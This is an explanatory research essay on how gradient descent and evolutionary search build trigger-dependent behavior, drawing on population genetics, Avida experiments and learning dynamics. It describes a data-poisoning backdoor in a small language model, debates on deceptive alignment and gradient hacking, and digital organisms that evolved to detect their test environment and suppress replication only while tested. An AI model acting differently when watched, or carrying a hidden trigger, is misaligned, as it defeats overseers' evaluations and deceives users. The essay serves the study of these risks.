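# Trigger-Dependent Behavior: What Gradient Descent Can Build and What Mutation Can

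## The question and the two search processes

A backdoored language model behaves normally until a particular cue appears in its input, then does something its owner didn't ask for. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) built a simple backdoor into SmolLM2-360M, a small open model with about 360 million weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes). Khilar trained the model to name capital cities. In many of the questions, the user suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, and the model is trained to reply "Lima" anyway. But in 12.5% of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and used the user's suggestion as the target answer. The finished model corrects the user's mistake unless the question follows "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees that the capital of Peru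 is Quito.

On 96 test prompts with a trigger phrase, Khilar's models followed the wrong suggestion nearly every time. On 96 prompts without one, they answered correctly about 88% of the time, roughly as often as they would have without a backdoor, so an owner who never typed the phrase would have no reason to suspect one.

The phrase is the *trigger*, and the behavior it switches on, agreeing with a mistaken user, is the *payload*. The *gate* is whatever in the network detects the phrase and activates the payload only when the phrase is present. It has to be fairly selective because Khilar also trained the models to answer honestly after decoy phrases that share some of the trigger's wording, so a network that only detected an unusual prefix would fail. "Gate" refers to a function, not a location in the network. When Khilar restored every weight that the detection method reads to its original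 value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

Behavior that depends on a trigger is *conditional*. A model that agreed with every mistaken user in every context would have the same payload, but its behavior would be unconditional. A *backdoor* is conditional behavior that someone planted, through the training data or by editing the weights. Conditional behavior can also arise without anyone planting it, and in systems other than neural networks. For example, an organism that acts differently while it is being tested has a gate and a payload in the same sense.

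Such behavior is interesting for a theory of search because its two parts seem to need each other. If Khilar's model had the payload without the gate, it would agree with wrong users everywhere, which would ruin its answers on the examples that lack the phrase, and those are the large majority. The gate alone would leave the model's output, and therefore its score, unchanged. How does a process that improves a system bit by bit get both?

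### Two ways to search

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. It starts from a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the targets, lower being better. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. The collection of all these slopes is the gradient. Training then moves every weight at once a small distance against its own slope,

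w_i → w_i − η · ∂L/∂w_i,

where L is the loss and η (the step size) is a small number that the programmer picks. Then it works out the slopes afresh at the new position and repeats, usually on a new batch of examples each time. No step is a trial. The procedure never builds a variant to find out how it does. It computes which way is downhill from where the model stands and goes there, and the slopes carry no direct information about what lies further off.

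Mutation and selection is a trial-and-error search that copies the current system, changes the copy at random, scores the result, and keeps variants that score better. In nature, the genome changes and the score is reproductive success. In a computer, the method can change anything, including the weights of a neural network, and engineers call such methods genetic algorithms. Each mutation is made without regard to whether it will help, but it can be large. A related method, evolution strategies, tries many random weight changes and moves the model along their score-weighted average, so it falls somewhere between gradient descent and genetic algorithms.

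CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, pointed out that natural selection mostly shapes the brain's architecture, starting state and learning rules, whereas gradient descent is itself a learning rule, chosen by engineers. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this is basically correct, though some evolutionary psychologists give learning within a lifetime a smaller role. Evidence about genomes therefore may not carry over directly to weights, and the cleanest test is to run both processes on the same network.

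Either search can be pictured as a walk over a *landscape*, which assigns a score to every possible genome or weight setting. The score is fitness or, for gradient descent, the loss with its sign reversed, so higher is always better. In a *fitness valley*, the intermediate forms score worse than both the starting point and the better form beyond them. On a *plateau*, the intermediates score the same as the start, so selection gives no direction. Khilar's backdoor could in principle present both obstacles. A search that built the payload first would go down into a valley, and one that built the gate first would wander on a plateau. A *coordinated change* consists of two or more changes that improve the score only when all of them are present.

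Large mutations can cross a fitness valley. *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), which trained networks to play games with a genetic algorithm, suggested that such a method might sometimes beat gradients partly because it can jump over a local optimum in the space of weights, while a gradient method without extras such as momentum cannot. The two methods differ less when mutations are small. *Genes did misalignment first*, an essay by an evolutionary biologist, starts from the analogy between evolution and gradient descent and cites Oly Sourbut's write-up of conditions under which they are mathematically equivalent. They can be equivalent because any smooth landscape looks like a tilted plane over a short enough distance, and on a tilted plane the random changes that survive selection point, on average, up the slope. Any difference in what the two can build therefore has to come from the size of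 the changes, the number of trials, the noise, or how the process carries variants forward. Sexual organisms also recombine genes from two parents, which has no counterpart in plain gradient descent.

### Existing, being reached, and being reached for nothing

Arguments about hidden behavior in AI systems often run three questions together.

One question is whether a network can *represent* a conditional behavior, meaning that some setting of its weights produces it. It nearly always can. As Khilar recounts, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors in certain simple networks that no efficient auditor can detect, even with access to all the weights, given standard cryptographic assumptions. But that construction requires an adversary who sets the weights directly.

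Whether a network can represent the behavior is a separate question from whether training *reaches* it when the training data reward it. A behavior is *reachable* if a given search process finds it, from a given start, in a realistic number of steps or trials. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that an attacker who installs a trigger detector by poisoning the training data needs training to learn that detector, so a detector that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way. A network might therefore be able to represent a detector whose trigger nobody can find, even though ordinary training can't reach it.

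Safety researchers worry most about whether a search reaches conditional behavior when nothing rewards it. In the usual example, deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training because it has other goals and expects good behavior to protect them. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that this requires several things, including long-term goals and an understanding that the model's behavior affects how training will change it, and that much depends on the order in which these develop. Wheaton notes that ordinary pretraining calculates the loss on each word separately, so training doesn't favor doing worse on one word to do better on a later one.

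*Gradient hacking extremely difficult* (2023) also casts doubt on gradient hackers, meaning models that steer their own training. It predicts that they would show up much more clearly under genetic algorithms than under gradient descent. It allows one exception, which is that in a very flat region of the loss landscape, gradient descent might remove such a structure so slowly that it survives an entire training run. But this does not explain how the structure would arise in the first place, which is harder than surviving.

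Khilar's result answers the question about rewarded behavior for one kind of trigger. Gradient descent builds the backdoor when one example in eight rewards it. The result doesn't show what would happen if no examples rewarded it, so people who cite planted backdoors as evidence that models will develop their own are leaving a gap in the argument.

### The exchange on LessWrong

A compact version of the dispute over coordinated change appears under a post on the forum LessWrong, *Why mesa-optimization is less likely under gradient descent*. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for training that produces a model that is itself an optimizer, with an objective that may differ from the loss. The post's main argument is that evolution should favor general-purpose machinery more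 strongly than gradient descent does, because a mutation is tested over a whole lifetime, whereas training computes each network update from single examples and averages over a batch. By the post's estimate, a human cortical neuron is used about 240 million times over 50 years.

The next comment, which reads like the author's second thoughts, is that neural networks change many weights per update, while natural selection can change only one thing at a time. On this view, gradient descent doesn't need every change to be useful in its own right, so it could build algorithms whose parts are useless until several are in place, possibly including dangerous algorithms.

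One replier doubts both halves of the argument, saying that a single mutation can have many effects, especially over a lifetime, and asking whether gradient descent also requires each weight update to be beneficial, at a much finer grain than evolution does. The replier then wavers and mentions *grokking*, which *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* describes as sudden generalization after a long stretch of overfitting. Someone else answers that genetic effects are mostly modular and additive, so the best prediction for two genes together is the sum of their separate effects. That may well be right on average, but it doesn't help much here because the dispute is about the rare combinations whose effects don't add up.

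The reply is right about the arithmetic of a single step. For a small step, the change in loss is approximately the sum, over all weights, of each weight's slope times its movement. Gradient descent moves weight i by −η times its slope g_i, so that weight contributes −η·g_i², which is never positive. Every weight that moves would therefore lower the loss if it moved alone, for a small enough step. A weight whose slope is zero does not move, even if changing it together with other weights would lower the loss. Even when 360 million weights change at once, this first-order sum includes no terms for interactions between their changes.

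*Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* draws the opposite conclusion from that observation. It argues that because gradient descent improves each parameter as if nothing else were changing, it would take a big coincidence for the updates to produce a structure whose parts depend on each other, while one mutation can introduce a whole new physical structure. This also overreaches. Gradient descent recalculates the slopes after every step, and one weight's slope generally depends on the current values of the others. In a toy model with one weight for the gate and one for the payload, a little of either makes it useful to increase the other, so coordination that is missing within a single step can build up over many steps.

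*Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms*, posted by the LessWrong user leogao in September 2021, gives a cleaner example of simultaneous change. A network contains two identical modules and a combining function that wrecks the output whenever the two disagree. A random mutation will almost never alter both modules in the same way, so a genetic algorithm preserves them, whereas gradient descent will change both together.

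As a numerical example, let a and b be the settings of the two modules, both starting at 0, and let the loss be −(a + b) + 1000(a − b)². Raising a alone by 0.1 makes the loss worse by 9.9. Raising both by 0.1 improves it by 0.2, but a random mutation that raises their sum by 0.2 helps only if the two changes match to within about 0.014. The slope is −1 for each setting, so gradient descent raises them together. With a step size above 0.0005, however, any slight mismatch between a and b would grow from step to step, so raising both by 0.1 takes at least 200 steps. Small mutations can also get there, because raising a alone by less than 0.001 lowers the loss and b can then catch up, so the modules in this version are protected only from mutations that are too large.

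The example also starts with both modules in place and a useful slope for each. It shows gradient descent following a narrow ridge, which is an advantage over large random changes. But the LessWrong comment was about building parts that are useless on their own, and it is unclear whether such a ridge exists for those.

Settling the exchange therefore requires facts about particular landscapes that neither side supplied. The most important is whether a faint version of the gate together with a faint version of the payload already improves the score. If it does, gradient descent has a slope to follow and no valley to cross. Khilar's starting model could presumably already tell "ledger" from other words, and repeating a user's suggestion is not a difficult skill, so training had to build very little from scratch. If instead a half-right gate scores exactly the same as no gate, the reply is right,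 and gradient descent is stuck on the plateau like other search processes.

For mutation, the outcome depends on how often one random change supplies both parts, and on how long a useless or harmful half-structure survives before the other half appears. Neutral changes spread by chance, and populations do cross fitness valleys, at rates that depend on population size and mutation rate. The comment therefore goes too far in treating the survival of a half-structure as impossible.

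Grokking, a sudden jump in test performance after a long delay, could be evidence for either side. The parts of the circuit may have been useless until they were all in place, or they may already have been lowering the training objective, which is what gradient descent follows. Most experiments that produced grokking also used regularization such as weight decay, which steadily pushes toward smaller weights and can give gradient descent a direction after the training examples no longer do. Settling this would require measuring whether the partly built circuit was already lowering the full training objective, including the regularization penalty, before the jump.

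## How mutation and selection assemble parts that work only together

Population geneticists can estimate how long a population will take to acquire a change that needs two mutations. The wait depends mostly on what the first mutation does on its own. The usual model is a population of N individuals that reproduce asexually, so a single line of descent has to pick up both mutations. Each newborn has a small chance μ of carrying any particular new mutation, so the mutation appears about N·μ times per generation. Nearly all of these copies disappear. Even helpful ones usually do, because the first carrier can easily die without offspring. If a mutation raises fitness by a small fraction s, each new carrier has only about a 2s chance of founding a lineage that takes over the population, or *fixes*.

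Suppose N is 1,000,000, μ is 10⁻⁸ and s is 0.05. The mutation then appears about once every 100 generations, and one in ten of these new copies spreads to the whole population. On average, it takes about 1,000 generations for a copy that will spread this way to appear.

### When the first mutation doesn't pay

Now suppose that the same 5% advantage needs two mutations, and that the first one alone does nothing or does harm. Ochs and Desai (2014), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, distinguish two ways of getting there. In *sequential fixation*, the first mutation spreads to the whole population by luck, and the second arises afterwards. This luck, which geneticists call drift, is strong in small populations and weak in large ones. If the first mutation lowers fitness by δ, a single carrier's chance of fixing is

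π = (e^(2δ) − 1) / (e^(2Nδ) − 1).

With δ = 0.01, this is about 0.003 in a population of 100 and less than 10⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰ in a population of a million.

Large populations have another route, *stochastic tunneling*, in which the first mutation never spreads. It keeps turning up and dying out, until one of its few carriers has a descendant with the second mutation before the lineage is gone. Successful crossings start at a rate of

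N·μ·p

per generation, where p is the chance that a new first mutant's lineage lasts long enough to produce a double mutant that goes on to fix. The formula Ochs and Desai use is p = −δ + √(δ² + 4μs). In a valley, where δ is much larger than 2√(μs), this is about 2μs/δ. On a plateau, where δ is zero, it is 2√(μs).

In the valley formula, a lineage with a disadvantage of δ produces about 1/δ individuals before it dies out, each individual has a chance μ of acquiring the second mutation, and a double mutant fixes with a probability of about 2s. Neutral lineages have no such typical size. Most die out within a few generations, but a rare one drifts up to tens of thousands of carriers, and these rare lineages account for most of the crossings, which is why the neutral case has a square root.

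With the numbers above, p is about 0.000045 on the plateau, and the population waits about 2.2 million generations. In a valley with δ = 0.01, p is 10⁻⁷ and the wait is about a billion generations. Compared with the wait for a single helpful mutation, the wait is about 2,000 times longer if the first mutation has no effect on fitness, and a million times longer if it lowers fitness by 1%.

Mutation must cross a fitness valley if it builds the payload before the gate, but only a plateau if it builds the gate first. If the mutation rates are the same, the gate-first route is about 450 times faster, so we would expect mutation to build conditional behavior in that order. This advantage depends on the gate having almost no effect on fitness while it is still useless. If the gate reduces fitness by even one part in 10,000, the wait rises from 2.2 million generations to about 10 million.

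### More than two parts

Real gates may need more than one mutation. In a valley, each further harmful step multiplies the wait by about δ/μ, here a million, because another short-lived lineage must happen to acquire the next mutation before it dies out.

| What the population needs | Approximate wait, in generations |
|---|---|
| One helpful mutation | 1,000 |
| Two mutations, the first neutral | 2.2 million |
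| Three mutations, the first two neutral | 50 to 100 million |
| Two mutations, the first costing 1% | 1 billion |
| Three mutations, with both intermediates 1% worse than the start | 1,000 trillion |

At one generation a day, crossing the two-step valley takes nearly three million years. Crossing the three-step valley takes nearly three trillion, about 200 times the age of the universe. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (Esser and Kraut, 2025) proved the general pattern for a related model, in which the time to cross a valley of L mutations scales as 1/(K·μ^L), where K sets the population size.

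Long plateaus are much easier to cross. A neutral mutation fixes by drift about once in 1/μ generations whatever the population size, so each extra neutral step adds at most about 100 million generations here and doesn't multiply the total. *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (Gokhale, Iwasa and colleagues, 2009) gives a formula with the same term, but its model has no backward mutations. In a real genome, further mutations would also break parts already in place, and selection wouldn't remove those mutations until the whole system worked.

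Evolution is faster if the parts can arrive in any order. Gokhale and colleagues found that when mutations are rare and the valley is deep, being able to acquire d mutations in any order speeds up the crossing only about d-fold. Five mutations can arrive in 120 different orders, but the crossing is only about five times faster, because nearly all the waiting is for the first harmful mutation to fix, and any of the five can be first.

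### Why medium-sized populations are the greediest

So far we have assumed that the population has no immediately helpful mutation available. Usually it does, and if that mutation fixes first, it may close off the better combination. Ochs and Desai model this as a race between one such mutation and one two-step path, only one of which can win. They call a population greedy if the immediately helpful mutation wins.

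If the rival mutation gives an immediate 2% advantage and the other numbers stay the same, the intermediate step still lowers fitness by 1% and the full combination still raises it by 5%. Their formulas then give a population of 10 about a 31% chance of ending up with the better combination, and a population of 100 about a 6% chance. For populations between 1,000 and a million, the chance is only about three in a million. It rises again in larger populations, but reaches 50% only at roughly a trillion individuals.

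Small populations do well here because drift outweighs a 1% disadvantage, so they enter the valley about as readily as they move uphill. They are still slow in absolute terms, since they produce few mutations of any kind. In very large populations, some first mutants are always present, and the rival needs hundreds of generations to spread, which gives a double mutant time to appear. A medium-sized population has neither advantage. Simulations by Ochs and Desai, with 1,000 runs per setting, showed the same dip at medium sizes.

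A large population holds many half-finished combinations at once and doesn't have to complete one change before starting the next. None of this supports the view from the LessWrong exchange that natural selection can change only one thing at a time. But that view is a fair approximation for a valley with rare mutations, because the waits are so long.

Actual landscapes also have many more routes than a model with two mutations. Nelson and Grishin (2019), in *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, simulated genes for tiny model proteins of up to 16 amino acids, in which fitness depended on how reliably the protein folded. In populations of 200 with about two new mutations per generation, roughly 3% of sampled genes had crossed a valley about 7% deep within the previous 25,600 generations, and about 36% had crossed one at least 2% deep. These rates are far higher than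 the worked example would suggest, mainly because mutations were so much more frequent. The deepest crossings produced little that was new, because in most of them the second mutation largely undid the first by putting back a similar amino acid at the same place.

A changing environment can help more. Esser and Kraut also studied what they call a pit stop, an intermediate form that is unfit on average but fit during one phase of a repeating cycle. The intermediate multiplies during that phase, which makes the next mutation much more likely. Mohanty, Sappington and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty*, found a similar speed-up when a genotype that usually produces a poor organism occasionally produces a very fit one.

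Conditional behavior seems well placed to benefit from this. If the trigger is a state of the environment that lasts for a while, an organism with an ungated payload does well while the trigger is present. The ungated payload reduces fitness only on average, so it can spread during that period, before any gate exists. This doesn't work if the trigger comes and goes within a single lifetime.

### Ofria's organisms

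Mutation and selection have produced computer programs that behaved differently when they were being tested. The programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed with one another. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the case in a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with such systems.

Charles Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. In his system, programs could run faster, and so replicate faster, by performing certain computing tasks. To keep that effect out of the experiment, he tried to prevent any improvement in replication rates. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated there. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

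Replication rates stayed flat and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to detect those numbers and stop replicating when they received them. They therefore looked harmless in the test, but in the main environment they performed the tasks and replicated faster than their ancestors.

In the terms used here, the test inputs were the trigger and halting was the payload. A mutation that only sped up replication was fatal, because the system deleted the mutant at once. But a lineage could safely acquire a mutation that only halted replication on the test inputs, since the test did not remove slow replicators and those inputs almost never came up elsewhere. After this neutral step, mutations that sped up replication could pass the test and spread by ordinary selection. Whether the lineage took that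 route is unknown, since Lehman and colleagues give no genomes and no count of how many populations did this. A single mutation might have supplied both the halting response and faster replication.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment, so the inputs no longer distinguished the test from that environment. Replication rates still kept improving. The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time, depending on the random inputs. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, its descendants benefited from the task half the time. If an organism faces only one test, one that performs the task with probability q passes with probability 1 − q and later gains in proportion to q. Its expected gain is therefore proportional to q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half.

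This second trick doesn't require detecting the test, so it is easier to evolve than the first and harder to remove by disguising the test. Ofria finally succeeded by dropping the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each lineage in the main environment and deleted any organism that was about to out-replicate its ancestors.

### Why gates came cheap

Most of what researchers know about conditional behavior in digital organisms comes from Avida, a software platform for experiments on them. An Avida genome is a list of instructions, typically 50 to a few hundred, drawn from a set of about 26. The organism reads numbers from its environment, manipulates them and outputs the results. If an output matches a rewarded logical operation on the inputs, such as AND or OR, the organism gets more processing time.

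*Phenotypic plasticity* is the ability of one genotype to produce different traits in different environments. Clune, Ofria and Pennock saw two kinds of useful plasticity evolve in Avida. In one, the organism executes the same instructions in every environment, and different inputs lead to different results. In the other, it executes different instructions depending on the input, as a program written by a human would. Which kind evolved depended on the environmental challenge.

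Plasticity is common even where nothing has selected for it. Fortuna (2022), in *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism*, sampled 512,000 genomes of 100 instructions each, 1,000 for every possible combination of nine logical operations, and ran each genome on up to 1,000 different sets of input numbers. About 45% of the genomes performed different operations on different inputs. About 29% of all the genomes did so while executing the same instructions every time, and 16% did so by executing different instructions.

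The reason is that Avida's instruction set includes commands that skip the next instruction if two stored numbers are equal, or that jump ahead by a stored number of places. When a stored number comes from the environment, such a command is already a crude gate, and a single mutation can insert one. This makes Ofria's story much less surprising. Most of the plasticity in Fortuna's sample was useless, since the genomes responded to arbitrary differences between arbitrary numbers. The ability to respond didn't have to evolve from scratch, but selection still had to find a response that matched something that mattered.

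Gates of this sort also slowed copying. Among the plastic genomes, those that changed their instructions with the input executed about 1,970 instructions per offspring, compared with about 990 for those that didn't. That is a large disadvantage where the fastest copier wins. But these figures are averages over random genomes, and selection would favor the gates that add the fewest executed instructions, which can be very short.

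Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, traced the evolution of one such gate, one mutation at a time. Each organism had a winding path to follow, gaining energy for steps on the path and losing energy for steps off it. Some squares carried a cue to turn left or right. The researchers added commands for moving, turning, sensing the current square and comparing a number with a constant. They ran 50 populations of up to 3,600 organisms each for about 11,000 generations. In one population, the organisms evolved to count their steps, although counting was not directly rewarded, and the researchers followed that lineage back to its ancestor.

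Movement evolved first, within seven generations, and nearly doubled fitness. The gate began to form around generation 290, when a jump command appeared. About 70 generations later a sensing command appeared just before it, with a modifier inherited from the ancestor between them. Together the three instructions read the square and skip ahead by the number there. An ordinary path square holds 0, so the organism skips nothing. A right turn holds 2 and a left turn holds 4. Skipping four instructions also skips the command to step forward, so the organism stays put while it turns.

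This gate gave no advantage when it was completed. More than 1,000 generations later, three mutations in a single offspring produced most of the counting routine that would make the gate valuable, but lowered fitness by about 3%. A later mutation completed the routine and nearly quadrupled the organism's metabolic rate (the speed at which it runs its program). Two loops then merged without affecting fitness, and small improvements accumulated over thousands of generations. The behavior on right-turn paths began to work only around generation 9,600, when one inserted instruction shifted another to position 128 in the genome, which happened to give the right number of steps.

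This lineage built the gate first, on a plateau, and then crossed a shallow valley, which is the more likely order according to the formulas. One lineage can't show that the order is typical. The design of the world also helped this lineage a lot, because the researchers had encoded the cues as small numbers that a jump command could use directly, so mutation only had to put sensing and jumping next to each other.

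The resulting behavior was brittle. On unfamiliar paths the organism sometimes turned the wrong way or got stuck in its own loop, and then it failed to replicate.

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Phenotypic Plasticity*, Lalejini and Ofria use Avida to investigate whether traits in general appear unconditionally before they become conditional, and whether imperfect plasticity comes before well-adapted plasticity. In a later thesis, Lalejini names partially plastic building blocks, mutation rate and environmental change as important for evolving useful plasticity. That fits the pit-stop idea, since a half-right gate in a changing environment is right some of the time, so selection can preserve it.

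Payloads that are disadvantageous in themselves can also evolve. Beckmann, McKinley and Ofria (2007) put digital organisms in an environment with a slowly diminishing resource, and the organisms evolved to sleep in response, even though an organism can do nothing else while it sleeps.

### Rewarding the steps in between

The clearest evidence on intermediate rewards comes from *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), which studied how Avida organisms evolve EQU, an operation that compares two 32-bit numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their bits agree. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions. The ancestral organism could only copy itself.

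Fifty populations of 3,600 organisms each evolved with rewards for nine operations. The simplest doubled an organism's processing speed, and EQU, the most complex, multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of these populations. It evolved in none of another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward, although these produced more genotypes on average (about 21 million each, against 12 million).

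No particular simpler operation had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve, as long as enough others were. The researchers also ran 360 populations in which one or two of the simpler operations earned nothing, and EQU still evolved in 124 of them.

In the population that the researchers examined most closely, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 would have destroyed the function. Only one of those 35 was new in that organism, so they did not arise in a single coordinated change. Selection had already been preserving 22 of them because simpler operations also needed them. Across all 23 populations, the last step took a single mutation in 19 cases and a double mutation in four.

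Even with these rewards, some lineages crossed fitness valleys. In the population just described, the mutation immediately before EQU knocked out a simpler operation and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever carried that genotype. One of them produced an offspring with EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in that offspring, EQU disappeared. This is an observed case of stochastic tunneling. Among the 23 populations, Lenski and colleagues found three cases in which EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

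A crossing like that would be extremely unlikely with the numbers in the worked example, mostly because the mutation rate there is much lower. In this Avida experiment, each possible substitution had about a one in 10,000 chance of occurring per copy, so in a population of 3,600 it appeared about every three generations. The crossing rate for a two-step valley is proportional to N·μ², so a population with μ = 10⁻⁸ would need around 360 billion members to match Avida's rate. By a rough calculation, one specific pair of mutations with a 50% drop in fitness between them would take about 30,000 generations, twice the length of a run. Many different pairs would work, though, so three such cases in 23 is not surprising.

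Experiments on signaling support the same conclusion. Kumawat and Bhat (2021), in *An interplay of resource availability, population size and mutation rate*, gave Avida organisms commands for sending numbers to their neighbors and retrieving numbers sent to them. Each command is useful only if another organism uses the other, so this is another pair of parts that work only together. One organism might compute OR and send the result to a neighbor, which only has to apply NOT to get NOR. NOR earned 8 units, compared with 4 for OR and 1 for NOT.

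They ran 100 populations of 50 to 500 organisms for each combination of conditions. At the higher of two mutation rates, 0.0075 per instruction, signaling evolved often, especially in larger populations and with more plentiful resources. At a rate ten times lower, the successful populations succeeded by copying their genomes faster. The supply of mutations probably explains part of this difference, but a high mutation rate also changes which genomes can survive, so the comparison doesn't isolate the crossing of plateaus. The signaling populations were also less fit than the best populations without signaling. As with EQU, the parts of the computation were rewarded separately, and sending a message carried no direct penalty.

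### Following the environment without a gate

Mutation can also produce what looks like conditional behavior without building a gate. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) alternated Avida populations of up to 22,500 organisms between two environments, where most tasks rewarded in one were penalized in the other. When the switch came about every 30 generations, the lineages evolved genomes that one or two mutations could change from suiting one environment to suiting the other.

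The researchers checked this by making every single and double mutant of the winning genomes, more than three million for each. In populations from the switching environment, a median of about 45,800 of these mutants were perfectly suited to the opposite environment, compared with a median of one in populations that had evolved only in the first environment. After a switch, mutants suited to the new environment were already present or soon appeared, and they took over.

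Here the population responds to the cue, while each organism does what its genome dictates. This response is easy to evolve by the standard of the two-step formulas, because the payload can be lost and regained one or two mutations at a time and no detector has to evolve first. But the cue must last long enough for selection to act. When the environment switched about every three generations, the lineages matched it much less well. If a trigger appears and vanishes within one lifetime, like Ofria's test inputs or a phrase in a prompt, the detector has to be inside the organism.

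## How gradient descent builds detection and response together

Gradient descent can build a detector and a response at the same time, as long as a faint version of at least one of them already exists. Two weights are enough to show how. Let u be how strongly the gate reacts to the trigger, and let v be the strength of the link from the gate to the payload. When the trigger is present, the payload appears with strength u·v. Training rewards a strength of 1, so the loss is

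L = ½(1 − uv)².

When the trigger is absent, the gate is silent and nothing happens. The slopes are

∂L/∂u = −v(1 − uv) and ∂L/∂v = −u(1 − uv),

so each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other. A stronger link steepens the slope for the gate, and a stronger gate steepens the slope for the link.

If both weights are exactly zero, both slopes are zero and gradient descent never changes the weights. This is a *saddle point*, where the loss is level but rises in some directions and falls in others. Here it falls when both weights move in the same direction and rises when they move in opposite directions. Mutation has the advantage at this one point, because half of all small random changes to the pair move both weights in the same direction, and all of those lower the loss.

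But networks start from small random weights, so they almost never start at exactly zero. From u = v = 0.01, both weights grow exponentially and reach 0.5 at a time of about 4.1, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The strength of the behavior is the product of the two weights, so at that point it is only 0.25. It reaches half strength at about 4.6, or 460 steps with a step size of 0.01. The loss falls by only about 1% during the first two units of time, and the behavior later goes from 10% to 90% of full strength between times 3.5 and 5.7. The loss curve therefore looks like a plateau followed by a sudden drop, even though both weights grow steadily from the first step.

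Starting with weights ten times smaller adds only 2.3 units of time. Opposite signs don't matter much either. If the weights start at 0.02 and −0.01, descent raises the negative weight past zero in about half a unit of time, and then both grow. Only a pair that starts with equal size and opposite signs, such as 0.01 and −0.01, converges to the saddle.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these equations as part of a theory of linear networks, whose units only add and scale their inputs. With one hidden layer and suitable starting weights, learning in such a network splits into independent pairs that each behave like u and v. A pair's learning time is inversely proportional to how strongly its input correlates with the desired output. In their simulations, small random starting weights gave nearly the same curves. So did a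 nonlinear network, though they warned that this match probably depends on the problem. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) uses the same product of two parameters to model how a network acquires a skill.

### A faint payload pays for itself

The gate in this model never reacts to anything but the trigger, so the model leaves out the harm done by an ungated payload. A third weight, b, which produces the payload on every input, puts the harm back. If the trigger appears in a fraction f of the examples, the loss becomes

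½f(1 − b − uv)² + ½(1 − f)b².

With f = 1/8, as in Khilar's backdoor, switching the payload fully on without a gate would raise the loss from 0.0625 to 0.4375. A search that built the payload first would enter this fitness valley. Gradient descent avoids it by raising b only to about 0.125, because a weak payload on every example lowers the loss on triggered examples more than it raises the loss on the others. As the gate and link grow, b shrinks back toward zero, and the behavior becomes conditional.

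So under this loss, the valley blocks a full-strength payload but not a weak one. Small mutations could take the same path. But the gated behavior now takes about 42 units of time to reach half strength, compared with 4.6 before, mostly because seven in eight examples provide no information about the trigger.

### When more than two parts start small

The wait grows much faster if the behavior is a product of more weights, because the slope for each weight is proportional to the product of all the others, and a product of several small numbers is tiny. The table shows how long every weight takes to reach 0.5 when all start at the same value.

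| Weights multiplied together | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Two | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Three | 98 | 998 |
| Four | 5,000 | 500,000 |

Rawal and DeWeese (2026) proved in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that the same pattern holds in nonlinear networks with smooth units. If r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary size, the time to leave the saddle doesn't depend on ε for r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like 1/ε^(r−2) for r ≥ 3. They tested this with one to six small layers by setting a single constant from one starting scale and predicting the escape times at the others. The predictions closely matched the measured times.

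How the escape time scales depends on how many parts start small, because the total number of layers and the width of the network change only the constant in front. A pretrained language model already has many working parts, and a backdoor that reuses them may need only one or two new ones. A network trained from scratch for the same behavior could fall in one of the lower rows of the table. Rawal and DeWeese's law also applies only when the target correlates with individual inputs, so it gives no escape time for a trigger that consists purely of a combination of inputs.

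Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that the saddle at zero also dominates early training in deep networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain with one theory how networks of several architectures learn more complex solutions as they move from one saddle to the next. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proofs that cover a whole training run exist for linear networks and for some two-layer networks on particular data, but the question is open for deeper networks.

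The best experimental test comes from the *induction head*, a circuit that detects one thing and responds with another. It lets a language model continue a pattern by finding an earlier match for the current item and copying what came after it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained small two-layer transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on an artificial task that needs this circuit. The loss plateaued and then dropped over roughly 200,000 training iterations.

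The researchers suspected that learning each of several parts depended on the others. They tested this by *clamping*, or supplying the correct output of one part from the start of training while the network learns the rest. When they supplied the first-layer part, which gives each position information about what came before it, the drop took about 75,000 iterations. When they supplied the copying part, it took about 50,000. When they supplied everything except copying, the network learned to copy smoothly, with no plateau. The two-weight model behaves the same way. With the gate finished and u held at 1, v reaches 0.5 in 0.7 units of time, with no plateau.

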